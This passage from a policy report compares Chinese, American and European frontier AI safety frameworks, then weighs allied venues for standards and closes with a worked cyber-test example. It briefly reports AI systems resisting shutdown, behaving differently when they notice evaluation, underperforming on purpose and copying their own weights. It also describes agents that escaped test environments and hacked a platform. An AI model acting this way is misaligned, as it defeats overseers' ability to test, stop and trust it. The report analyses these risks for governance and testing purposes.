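| May | Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | Reference document |
| July | Methods for classifying and grading the security of AI applications | Draft national standard |
| July | Practice guidelines for AI browsers | Draft practice guide |
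| September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance |

Most of this work concerns applications. The January draft lists two large state banks, the data centres of several ministries, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi among its authors. The May guidelines cover developing, providing and using AI applications. Their official description is a "principle-based and reference technical document" (World Internet Conference, 2026). The browser guidelines were open for comment for only two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

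The grading standard may take much longer. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry both give the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, 14 months after the draft came out. The year could be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 would have allowed exactly 60 days for comments. If 2027 is right, the final standard will appear more than two years after the framework that called for it, which is no faster than many international committees produce standards.

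Grading AI by its application also works poorly for frontier models. The model in the earlier cyberattack example is dangerous before anyone builds a product with it. A developer that releases an open-weight model cannot know what it will be used for or how many people it will affect, as a hospital can for a system it uses on its patients. The "level of intelligence" factor could in principle identify a dangerous model if TC260 said how to measure it. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in 2.0 still high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

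A more promising project began in July 2026, when the Standardization Administration of China approved work on a national standard for the safety of AI agents. Unlike the framework, the standard would be mandatory for Chinese companies. A Chinese industrial security centre's weekly bulletin called it the first of its kind in the world. Approval only starts the drafting, so it is too early to say whether the standard will cover severe risks or more ordinary problems, such as agents that make unwanted purchases. The same bulletin reported that China's planning agency had promised to speed up work on a national AI law.

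### The Chinese framework beside NIST's and the EU's

The table compares version 2.0 with the NIST framework and with the part of the EU code of practice that covers severe risks:

| Subject | TC260 Framework 2.0 | NIST framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training | Only in a 2024 supplement on generative AI | Signatories must assess the risk |
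| Cyberattack | Lists AI-assisted attacks as a risk | Only in the 2024 supplement, apart from general security | Signatories must assess the risk |
| Loss of control | People keep the final decision, with circuit breakers for extreme situations | Be able to override or switch off a system that misbehaves | Signatories must assess the risk |
| Open-weight models | Warns of spreading defects and criminal misuse, and advises more assessment | Monitor any pre-trained model used in a product | Covers those with systemic risk |
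| Political content | A central concern | No rules on political views | No rules on political views, but covers harmful manipulation |
| Required tests | None, though it calls for a safety assessment system | None, though it recommends regular testing | Signatories must test for severe risks, largely by methods they choose |
| Thresholds | Five risk grades, but no capability threshold | Each organisation sets its own tolerance | Each developer sets measurable risk tiers |
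| Enforcement | None of its own | None of its own | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |

The Chinese and American frameworks are closer to each other on tests, thresholds and enforcement than either is to the European code. A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco could find that its model helps with hacking, record the finding, and release the model without breaching its national framework. A signatory to the EU code would have to compare the result with a risk tier it had set in advance. Because Western governments also disagree about obligations, it makes little sense to ask how far China is from "the West" on them.

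The frameworks differ more clearly on political content, where China does have binding duties. TC260's 2024 standard for generative AI requires a range of tests before a service launches, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with CAC. China therefore already has a system in which developers must test models and show the results to a regulator. The tests mostly cover what the model says, but officials could add a test of hacking ability without setting up a new system.

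All three documents are weak on open-weight models, which matter most in China because its developers release many of the best ones. Sheehan and Singer describe 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models. It warns that defects in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer are unsatisfied with its proposed remedy, which is simply to assess such flaws more.

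Version 3.0 acknowledges more openly that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot update every copy. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a state television interview, Version 3.0 also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. The list may restrain a company with a reputation to lose, but it will do little to stop an anonymous attacker. It also does not settle whether a developer should withhold a model that is too dangerous to release.

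### From "loss of control" to something a tester could check

Version 2.0 puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and says people should keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's work. For "extreme situations", it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", which are ways to stop a system at once.

An auditor could check part of this today by asking to see the stop button, finding out who may press it, and watching someone use it. If the button cuts the system's power or network connection from outside, testing it is ordinary engineering, since the model doesn't have to cooperate. But the button stops only the copies that the operator controls, not an agent that has copied itself to another machine or an open-weight model that someone else is running.

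Testing whether the model itself will stop when ordered to is harder. A tester might give an agent a long task on an isolated network and order it to stop at random moments. The standard would have to say how quickly it must stop, what counts as resistance, whether the agent can reach its own shutdown script, and how many trials are enough. If the agent stopped properly in all 300 independent trials, the tester could be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a hundred times under those conditions. That might not be good enough for an agent that receives thousands of orders a day. Version 2.0 sets no figures for stopping time, number of trials or acceptable failure rate.

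Even a long run of passed tests could be misleading. Version 3.0 warns that some models behave differently once they notice an evaluation, and a model that accepts shutdown in a laboratory may not do so elsewhere. In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government think tank, reported that testing AI safety was becoming harder and that defences were still exploratory. When 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

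Unclear terms can also hide disagreements about standards. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. It proposes that the term has two sides: a system stops working according to rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it. These call for different tests, and an agent that ignores its instructions but halts on command would fail only the first. Chinese and American experts could both sign a text against "loss of control" and then disagree about whether that agent had passed.

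The American guidance of October 2026 on runaway agents has a similar gap, because it sets no pass mark and no time limit within which a developer must be able to stop an agent. Both governments can describe the danger and name a sensible safeguard, but neither can yet say when the safeguard is good enough.

### What laboratories and companies have promised

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed Chinese counterpart to a Western company's safety framework. It follows much the same sequence as the risk management standard ISO 31000, from identifying risks to treating them, and adds two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. If a model crosses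 a red line, the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend development or deployment.

This passes the test of content because it specifies when a developer should stop. The laboratory also applied it to recent models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed that the hacking result is now out of date.

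The Shanghai framework's methods are much closer to those in OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's frameworks than to anything from TC260. But the framework only recommends red lines, and the laboratory behind it cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek observe them.

Chinese companies' own promises are vaguer. An industry alliance published a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other institutes presented an expanded version that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reported that CAICT would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. If CAICT publishes results for each company, outsiders could compare them with the commitments.

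Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined the 2024 Seoul pledges, whose signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, but none of the twelve company frameworks METR counted was Chinese. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because some Western signatories had not published one either.

Moonshot took the clearest recent action by a Chinese developer when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Removing the material still makes sense for an open-weight model, because users can strip out refusals more easily than they can add knowledge the model never learned.

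No public evidence shows why Moonshot removed the hacking material. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework advises developers to keep sensitive data out of training, but that advice names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles rather than hacking. Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks much more space, but it came out less than six weeks before the model. Moonshot also had another reason to act, since the July report on Kimi K3 was bad publicity for a company with customers abroad.

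### A systematic search for common ground

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American documents. In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. They read them in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

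They called overlap strong if most of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the understanding or emphasis mostly differed. Their summary gives these results:

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Transparency to users, reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Robustness, bias, interpretability, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity | Outside audits, registration, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
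| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on inputs such as computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

The countries agreed more about the risks than about how to govern them. Seven of the eight risks show at least moderate overlap, but only seven of the twelve governance approaches do. The approaches with weak overlap include liability and disclosure, which do the most to hold companies accountable.

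"Dangerous capabilities," the category closest to frontier safety, rated only moderate because American and Chinese documents treated these risks differently. American documents addressed whether a model makes it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than it would be with the internet alone. A CAICT benchmark tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. A model can pass a content test by refusing to answer and still do badly on a test of how much it could help someone build a weapon. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of its generative AI standard but dropped the reference in a later draft.

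Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not calculate how consistently different people coded the same passage. The American sample relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the study came out. Government departments supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied almost half of the Chinese ones, so the study partly compares the American government with Chinese industry. It also provides little evidence of how strict the rules are, because two countries can agree on what reliability means but require very different levels of it.

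The study's timing matters even more, because the researchers finished their analysis in June 2024, before the first TC260 framework. The Chinese documents have since moved towards the American concerns of 2023 about weapons, loss of control and deceptive models. Washington's position on these subjects has changed at least twice, first when the Biden order ended and then when new guidance was issued in 2026. A repeat of the study today would probably find more overlap on dangerous capabilities, though perhaps not on liability.

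Their advice on standards is cautious given how much common ground they found. They recommend talks in ISO or a new forum, but only on commercial product safety, such as reliability and robustness. They would leave capabilities that affect national security to talks between governments. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would therefore fall outside the proposed standards talks.

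### Whose safety the framework protects

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. Version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards, and CAC released 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative. But both versions had official English translations and called for international cooperation. The audience matters because a government has less reason to exaggerate its worries when instructing its own officials than when addressing foreign diplomats.

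Wong and Fedasiuk argue that safety in China has so far meant above all the security of the regime, and their view has some support. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. Traces of this concern with content remain even in the technical parts of 3.0, which describe prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, as a way to make the model produce "illegal information". In Chinese law this includes content that threatens state power or national unity. A Western security engineer would worry first about stolen data or a hijacked agent.

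The two readings are compatible because Wong and Fedasiuk describe the rules that bind Chinese developers, while Sheehan and Singer describe what Chinese experts have begun to recommend. A regime that puts its own survival first also has good reason to fear an AI it cannot control. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, who listed national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity together as aims of 2.0. A shutdown test would serve all three aims, whereas a content filter would serve social stability as the party understands it but would not stop a model from copying its own weights.

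If Beijing cared only about regime security, one would expect the sections on weapons and loss of control to stay in the guidance while content rules kept gaining legal force. That has happened so far, but the record is short. Sheehan and Singer add that Beijing currently puts development ahead of risk in both words and practice, and version 3.0 still calls promoting innovation the top priority. Washington also puts development ahead of risk.

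### Shared words, partly shared methods, few shared duties

Chinese and Western documents overlap most in vocabulary. They now name the same severe risks, including models that underperform on purpose, and often describe them in the same way. A committee such as SC 42 could therefore probably agree on definitions of loss of control or a control incident, even if it had to resolve the ambiguity that the Tsinghua glossary found.

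Chinese and Western methods partly overlap. The Shanghai framework and the Western company frameworks both use capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A 2023 Chinese standard on machine-learning security calls for adversarial testing, including with full access to a model's inner workings. At the launch of 3.0, Li Yangchun, of the state institute that helped to draft it, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, an arrangement familiar to European officials. But TC260 grades applications, whereas frontier developers grade models, and the Chinese tests still focus more on content.

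Binding duties in China and the West hardly overlap. China's mandatory testing mostly covers content. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to address severe risks, California requires them to follow their own safety frameworks, and the US federal government mostly asks for cooperation. Chinese and American documents have similar passages on loss of control, but these describe the problem and don't show that the two countries are close to a common standard.

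### Why the documents grew alike during the rivalry

The Chinese text moved closer to Western concerns in years when relations were poor, and version 3.0 reflects those tensions. It lists certain countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk for AI and describes them as maliciously cutting off chips, software and services. It also criticises closed models, which most leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot inspect their safety rules. Both complaints appear within a few pages of the warnings about deceptive models, so the drafters were evidently willing to learn from American tests while resenting American policy.

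The standards are probably similar mainly because both sides draw on the same evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Tencent white paper referred to American model evaluations, and several of the incidents in 3.0 resemble ones that Western developers and researchers had published. TC260 and the US agencies issued their advice on runaway agents within about six weeks of each other, after a summer of reports about such agents. Experts who read the same reports tend to write similar warnings, even when their governments are rivals. If so, the overlap depends on the reports staying public, and the American decision to classify some assessments of models' cyber abilities could reduce it.

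Rivalry may also have encouraged the resemblance. China wants other countries to see it as a responsible AI power, and it helps to have a framework that covers the risks on every international agenda. One Chinese expert told China Daily that version 2.0 of the framework brought the country further into line with international norms while offering a Chinese solution. A government competing for reputation can write good standards with little effort, but it has less reason to take on the burden of enforcing them. This may be why China's standards resemble Western ones much more in their wording than in the duties they impose.

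The mandatory standard on agents will show whether China is willing to accept those costs. If the final text requires developers to pass a shutdown test with a stated number of trials and a pass mark, China will have a binding technical requirement on loss of control, which the United States lacks at the federal level. American delegates to SC 42 would then have to decide whether to propose a similar requirement there or oppose one because China wrote it first.

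## Moving frontier safety standards to allied venues

The SC 42 committee would probably take about three years to publish a shutdown test proposed by Chinese or American delegates. Governments that do not want to wait can write the test in an allied venue, a forum where only aligned countries or firms agree on standards or test methods. One such forum, a network of AI safety institutes, has existed since 2024, and governments and companies proposed several more in 2026.

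### What a small group can do better

A small group of institutes can work faster than ISO and IEC, which require months of votes and comments. The institutes can agree on a test in a meeting and start running it. CAISI and its British counterpart, for example, published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 without a ballot. A small group can also replace a test as soon as models outgrow it.

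Members of an allied venue can share test material that is too dangerous to publish. A realistic test of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon contains details that would help a real attacker, and a hacking test may use unpatched software flaws. Allies already have secure channels for sharing such material. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments agree to explore sharing how they test advanced AI, partly through their national cyber security agencies, though the statement is not legally binding.

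However, even close allies keep some results from each other. The NSA's director, for example, decides when to share the classified American assessments of models' cyber abilities. A group of ten institutes cannot build a common test on results that one member withholds.

The EU has binding duties on severe risks and the US federal government has hardly any, so the same bad test result could have legal consequences in the EU but none under US federal law. This weakens supporters' further argument that allies have similar laws and one test could therefore serve all their regulators.

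### What a small group gives up

The most obvious drawback is that a test agreed by ten allied institutes does not bind a developer in Hangzhou. If that developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, it is available everywhere within hours.

A small group also has less legitimacy, because countries outside it face the same risks from frontier models but have no say in the test. They may reasonably suspect that the group's rich members chose the requirements to suit their own companies, especially if the first published results are about Chinese models.

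World Trade Organization rules also favour universal bodies. A product regulation based on an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade. A closed group's standard may not qualify. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a definition agreed under a dolphin conservation treaty was not an international standard, because new countries could join the treaty only by invitation.

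A test agreed by ten invited institutes would probably fail for the same reason. A member country could still require it by law, but if China complained, that country would have to defend the requirement on its merits, perhaps as a security measure. These rules cover trade in goods, so it is unclear how much they matter for an AI model that customers download or use over the internet.

One answer to all three objections is that small groups can grow. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that the allied institutes could develop into an international AI agency, modelled on the nuclear inspection agency. They would start by testing models, then agree on safeguards, and later monitor compliance and inspect data centres. Countries would have a reason to join because only those with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

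Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar incentive in the *Financial Times* in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted a US-led international forum that would set accepted standards, analyse risks impartially, and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules.

Both plans require the allies to control something that outsiders need. Belfield acknowledges that his would be much less effective if developers found ways to train frontier models without huge concentrations of chips. Altman's plan has a more immediate problem, because a government that dislikes the forum's rules can download a capable Chinese model for free.

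### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) is the most systematic attempt to match members to tasks. It compares three groups. The first is the ten countries that signed a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States), plus the EU. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories. The third is SC 42, which then had 39 participating members and 26 observers.

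The paper judges each group by three criteria. Responsiveness is how quickly the group can write a standard and revise it as AI changes. Legitimacy depends on whether the relevant countries and other interested parties take part and endorse the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements specific enough to check.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable task |
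|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The case for setting thresholds among allies is that a threshold reflects how much risk a society will accept, so countries with similar values should agree on one more easily. Incident plans could build trust between rivals without requiring shared values. SC 42 suits vocabulary and rules for connecting systems, which work best when everyone uses them.

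The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The low rating for SC 42's expertise seems harsh. The paper bases it on the national standards bodies, which are generalists, but specialists from companies and universities do most of the drafting. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company takes part in SC 42. The paper's argument that industry could dominate the committee is more convincing. As a remedy, it proposes that the institutes advise their national bodies and get their own staff into the working groups.

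A bigger difficulty is that the paper assigns thresholds to the Seoul group, which has the least reach. Thresholds are the part of a frontier safety standard most weakened when a developer outside the group ignores them. The paper responds that the group could submit its finished work to SC 42, and that other countries might copy a good standard voluntarily, as they have copied some EU rules. It calls the second possibility "the AISI effect".

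The paper also assumed that the Seoul signatories would remain like-minded, which was reasonable in 2024. A small group can move fast only if its largest member, in this case the United States, wants the same things as the rest. Since 2024, the United States has told its institute to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. At a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

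### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes began working as a group in November 2024, when the US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. Germany and Italy were not founding members either, although they had signed the Seoul declaration. Kenya joined without having signed it.

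The network has mainly run joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. A larger multilingual exercise followed in 2025.

The third exercise came closest to frontier safety. In July 2025, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They focused on how to run such tests consistently and did not try to rank the models. Two institutes can get very different scores from the same model if they give the agent different tools, time limits or instructions, so a common threshold would mean little without an agreed procedure.

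In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the American and British institutes had done earlier that year. The new name describes the work more accurately, because the network compares and improves test methods but cannot require anyone to use them.

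No ISO or IEC standard appears to have come directly from these exercises. The closest link is Singapore, which led much of the joint testing and now has its own SC 42 project on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. If that project borrows from the joint tests, it will be the first clear example of the route the 2024 paper recommended. So far, the network has produced methods that a standard could use, but no required test, threshold or minimum safeguard.

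China's absence cannot explain this. The network never set out to write binding requirements, and most of its members would need a wider mandate and more staff to do so, as the 2024 paper warned. Excluding China may remove one source of delay, but it does not provide that mandate or staff.

### OpenAI's plan for American leadership

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI proposed building on these institutes and called on the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists the countries whose institutes would take part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work.

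Compared with the network's founding members, this list adds Germany and India but leaves out the European Commission, which enforces the only continent-wide binding duties on severe risks. A standard written without the Commission could still influence European practice, but it would be harder to fit into the AI Act.

The proposal focuses especially on recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of developing their successors. The company says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It fears that people could lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understand. It cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a preview of the danger, though it says self-improvement was not the direct cause. In that incident, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments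 and hacked the model-sharing platform.

Constantin describes three subjects that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company is already autonomous;
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

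The first would fill a gap in existing standards. It suits a small group, since companies are unlikely to reveal how they automate research to a committee full of competitors. The second could produce a real safety provision, because it specifies when a person must step in.

OpenAI stressed that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The company compared this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up their authority. The comparison makes the plan look slightly stronger than it is, because airlines must follow safety rules once national regulators adopt them, whereas OpenAI's proposal would not require governments to adopt the standards at all.

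China is not among the ten countries, but OpenAI says that the standards should not favour particular countries, companies or business models, and that the work should consult developers of both open and closed models. This would allow the institutes to listen to a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot, but the right to comment is much weaker than China's vote in SC 42. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* presents common standards as something that democracies are discussing among themselves and that the United States has an opportunity to lead.

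Washington was making tentative approaches to Beijing at the time, including over a possible hotline, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. This made the plan look less like a substitute for talking to China. A government could agree on standards for test methods with its allies and keep a separate channel to China for emergencies.

### Hassabis's industry-funded tester

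In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the other prominent proposal, for a new American body to test frontier models before developers release them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers and investment firms. He wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for leading experts and the computing power for large-scale tests.

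Company fees like those that fund FINRA would solve the funding problem better than anything the rivalry with China has produced. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, and the largest AI companies could easily exceed that if each paid a small share of its testing costs. But an organisation that depends on a few companies for money may hesitate to fail their models. Most American brokers are also legally required to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI tester without such powers would have to rely on companies choosing to stay.

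OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. Later that month, it promised to build a voluntary effort on industry standards "with or without government support". It also said it would advocate compatible international methods for deciding when AI development should slow down or stop. No existing ISO standard includes such a method.

The plan soon drew an objection from an allied country. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so he has a clear interest in the matter, but a Chinese developer might make much the same complaint. Excluding China from a venue does not settle how the remaining members share power,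 and a smaller company has good reason to fear tests designed around the budgets of the largest ones.

### What governments signed

In the same week as OpenAI's proposal, another group of countries asked for something more demanding. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

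The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also asked UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

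The group is small, but it is not an allied venue in the usual sense, because it includes Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as Germany, Canada and Australia, and any other country could add its name. It also calls for an eventual universal institution. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, were not on the original list, so neither had agreed to any of this.

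Seven weeks later, a third group made more specific promises. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, whose chief executive had complained of a cartel two months earlier.

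The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to set up a public repository that could hold test tools and protocols. Developers promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The declaration gives the institutes' network a role in making test methods comparable and available to countries in different regions.

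This is the clearest sign so far that governments want allied test methods to become standards. But the declaration contains no threshold, required test or deadline. Its promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" applies to standards that national authorities have established or recognised, and few authorities have any for frontier models. The US government did not sign, although three large American developers did. American companies may therefore follow a framework that other governments write, the reverse of what OpenAI proposed in September.

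### Industry venues

Frontier developers already have a small group of their own, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum funds safety research and publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

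All six companies are American, and they have had years to talk without Chinese competitors present. Yet their safety frameworks still differ on basic points, such as how many thresholds to set and which risks to cover. They have not settled on a common threshold, which suggests that a small, friendly membership is not enough to produce one.

The Appia Foundation is newer and broader. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in June 2026 with 13 members. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft develop AI models. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Ericsson and Arm design or make industrial equipment and electronics. Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI work on AI compliance or insurance, and the remaining member is Mastercard. None of the 13 is Chinese, but the foundation invites other organisations to join.

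Appia plans to turn general standards, such as those from ISO and IEC, into detailed criteria that an assessor can check. Its specifications will be modular. Suppose a bank buys a customer service tool built on another company's model. If the model's developer has already shown that the model meets the relevant modules, the tool's maker can reuse that evidence and test only its own part.

This could give a frontier safety standard customers who ask for proof, which it badly needs. But at its launch, Appia had plans and a structure but no finished specifications, and its director spoke mostly about decisions on loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI hopes that Appia will also cover practices for frontier models. That will depend on whether members such as Mastercard and Siemens care enough about severe risks to spend their engineers' time on them.

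Appia also has an unusually direct route to a universal body. Its host, the Joint Development Foundation, has been able to submit finished specifications to JTC 1 without going through the usual drafting stages. Two Linux Foundation projects became ISO/IEC standards this way. OpenChain, on complying with open-source licences, did so in 2020, and SPDX, a format for listing software components, in 2021. Both covered much less contentious subjects than dangerous AI, but they show that a specification can start in a small group and still reach ISO.

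### A cyber test agreed by ten institutes

Suppose institutes from ten allied countries agree on a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. The test uses a simulated company network like the one CAISI and the British institute used to test Kimi K3. If a model completes the whole attack in at least 20 percent of attempts, the developer should add safeguards before release and should not publish the model's weights.

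The institutes first have to agree on a testing procedure. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations lists what a tester should disclose, including the tools available to the model, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the computing resources. All ten institutes would need to use the same settings for each of these. They also have to agree on how many attempts to run, because a model that succeeds only some of the time can pass or fail by luck.

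Working together helps a great deal. The table gives the chance that a model reaches the 20 percent mark if one institute runs ten attempts, and if all ten institutes pool their results from 100 attempts. It assumes that attempts are independent and that every institute uses the same set-up.

| Model's true success rate | One institute, 10 attempts | Ten institutes, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
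| 20% | 62% | 54% |
| 30% | 85% | 99% |

An institute testing alone would wrongly flag about one in four models that are well below the threshold and miss about one in seven that are well above it. Ten institutes that pool their attempts would almost never make either mistake, though they still couldn't reliably classify a model right at the threshold.

Now suppose a Chinese company is preparing to release an open-weight model with a true success rate of 30 percent. Nothing obliges it to take the test, but it might do so if foreign customers ask for the result or if it wants to avoid the bad publicity that Kimi K3 received. It would not have to endorse the test publicly. If the institutes published the procedure and a practice network, the company could run the attack privately, find the problem, and remove some hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.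 That would improve safety, although nobody outside the company could confirm it.

The company could just as easily refuse. Its home regulator does not require the test, its experts did not help choose the 20 percent threshold, and it may believe that the institutes want to embarrass Chinese competitors. If it releases the weights anyway, the institutes can download the model, run 100 attempts and report that it crosses the threshold. Their result would be accurate and useful to people defending networks, but it would come too late for the main safeguard, because nobody can recall the weights.

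The allies could respond by barring the model from government contracts or asking cloud companies not to host it. The developer would lose some sales, which might persuade it to take the test next time. These measures would do little to stop an attacker, who can run the model on rented or private machines.

A year later, Britain proposes the test at SC 42. The allied work makes this first step easier, because the ten countries can readily supply the five experts a proposal needs. The later votes are harder to win. With 30 countries voting, as in the earlier example, the enquiry draft needs 20 in favour, so the allies need ten more votes from countries that had no say in the original test. Some will welcome a tested procedure they could not have afforded to develop. Others may ask why they should accept someone else's threshold, and China could block the draft if seven other countries also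 voted against it.

The most likely compromise would keep the procedure and drop the 20 percent threshold. The standard would require developers to run a stated number of attempts and report the results in a common format, while each government set its own threshold. This standard would still meet this report's criterion for content because it requires a test, but two governments could respond to the same result in opposite ways. The allies could keep their threshold in their own laws and contracts.

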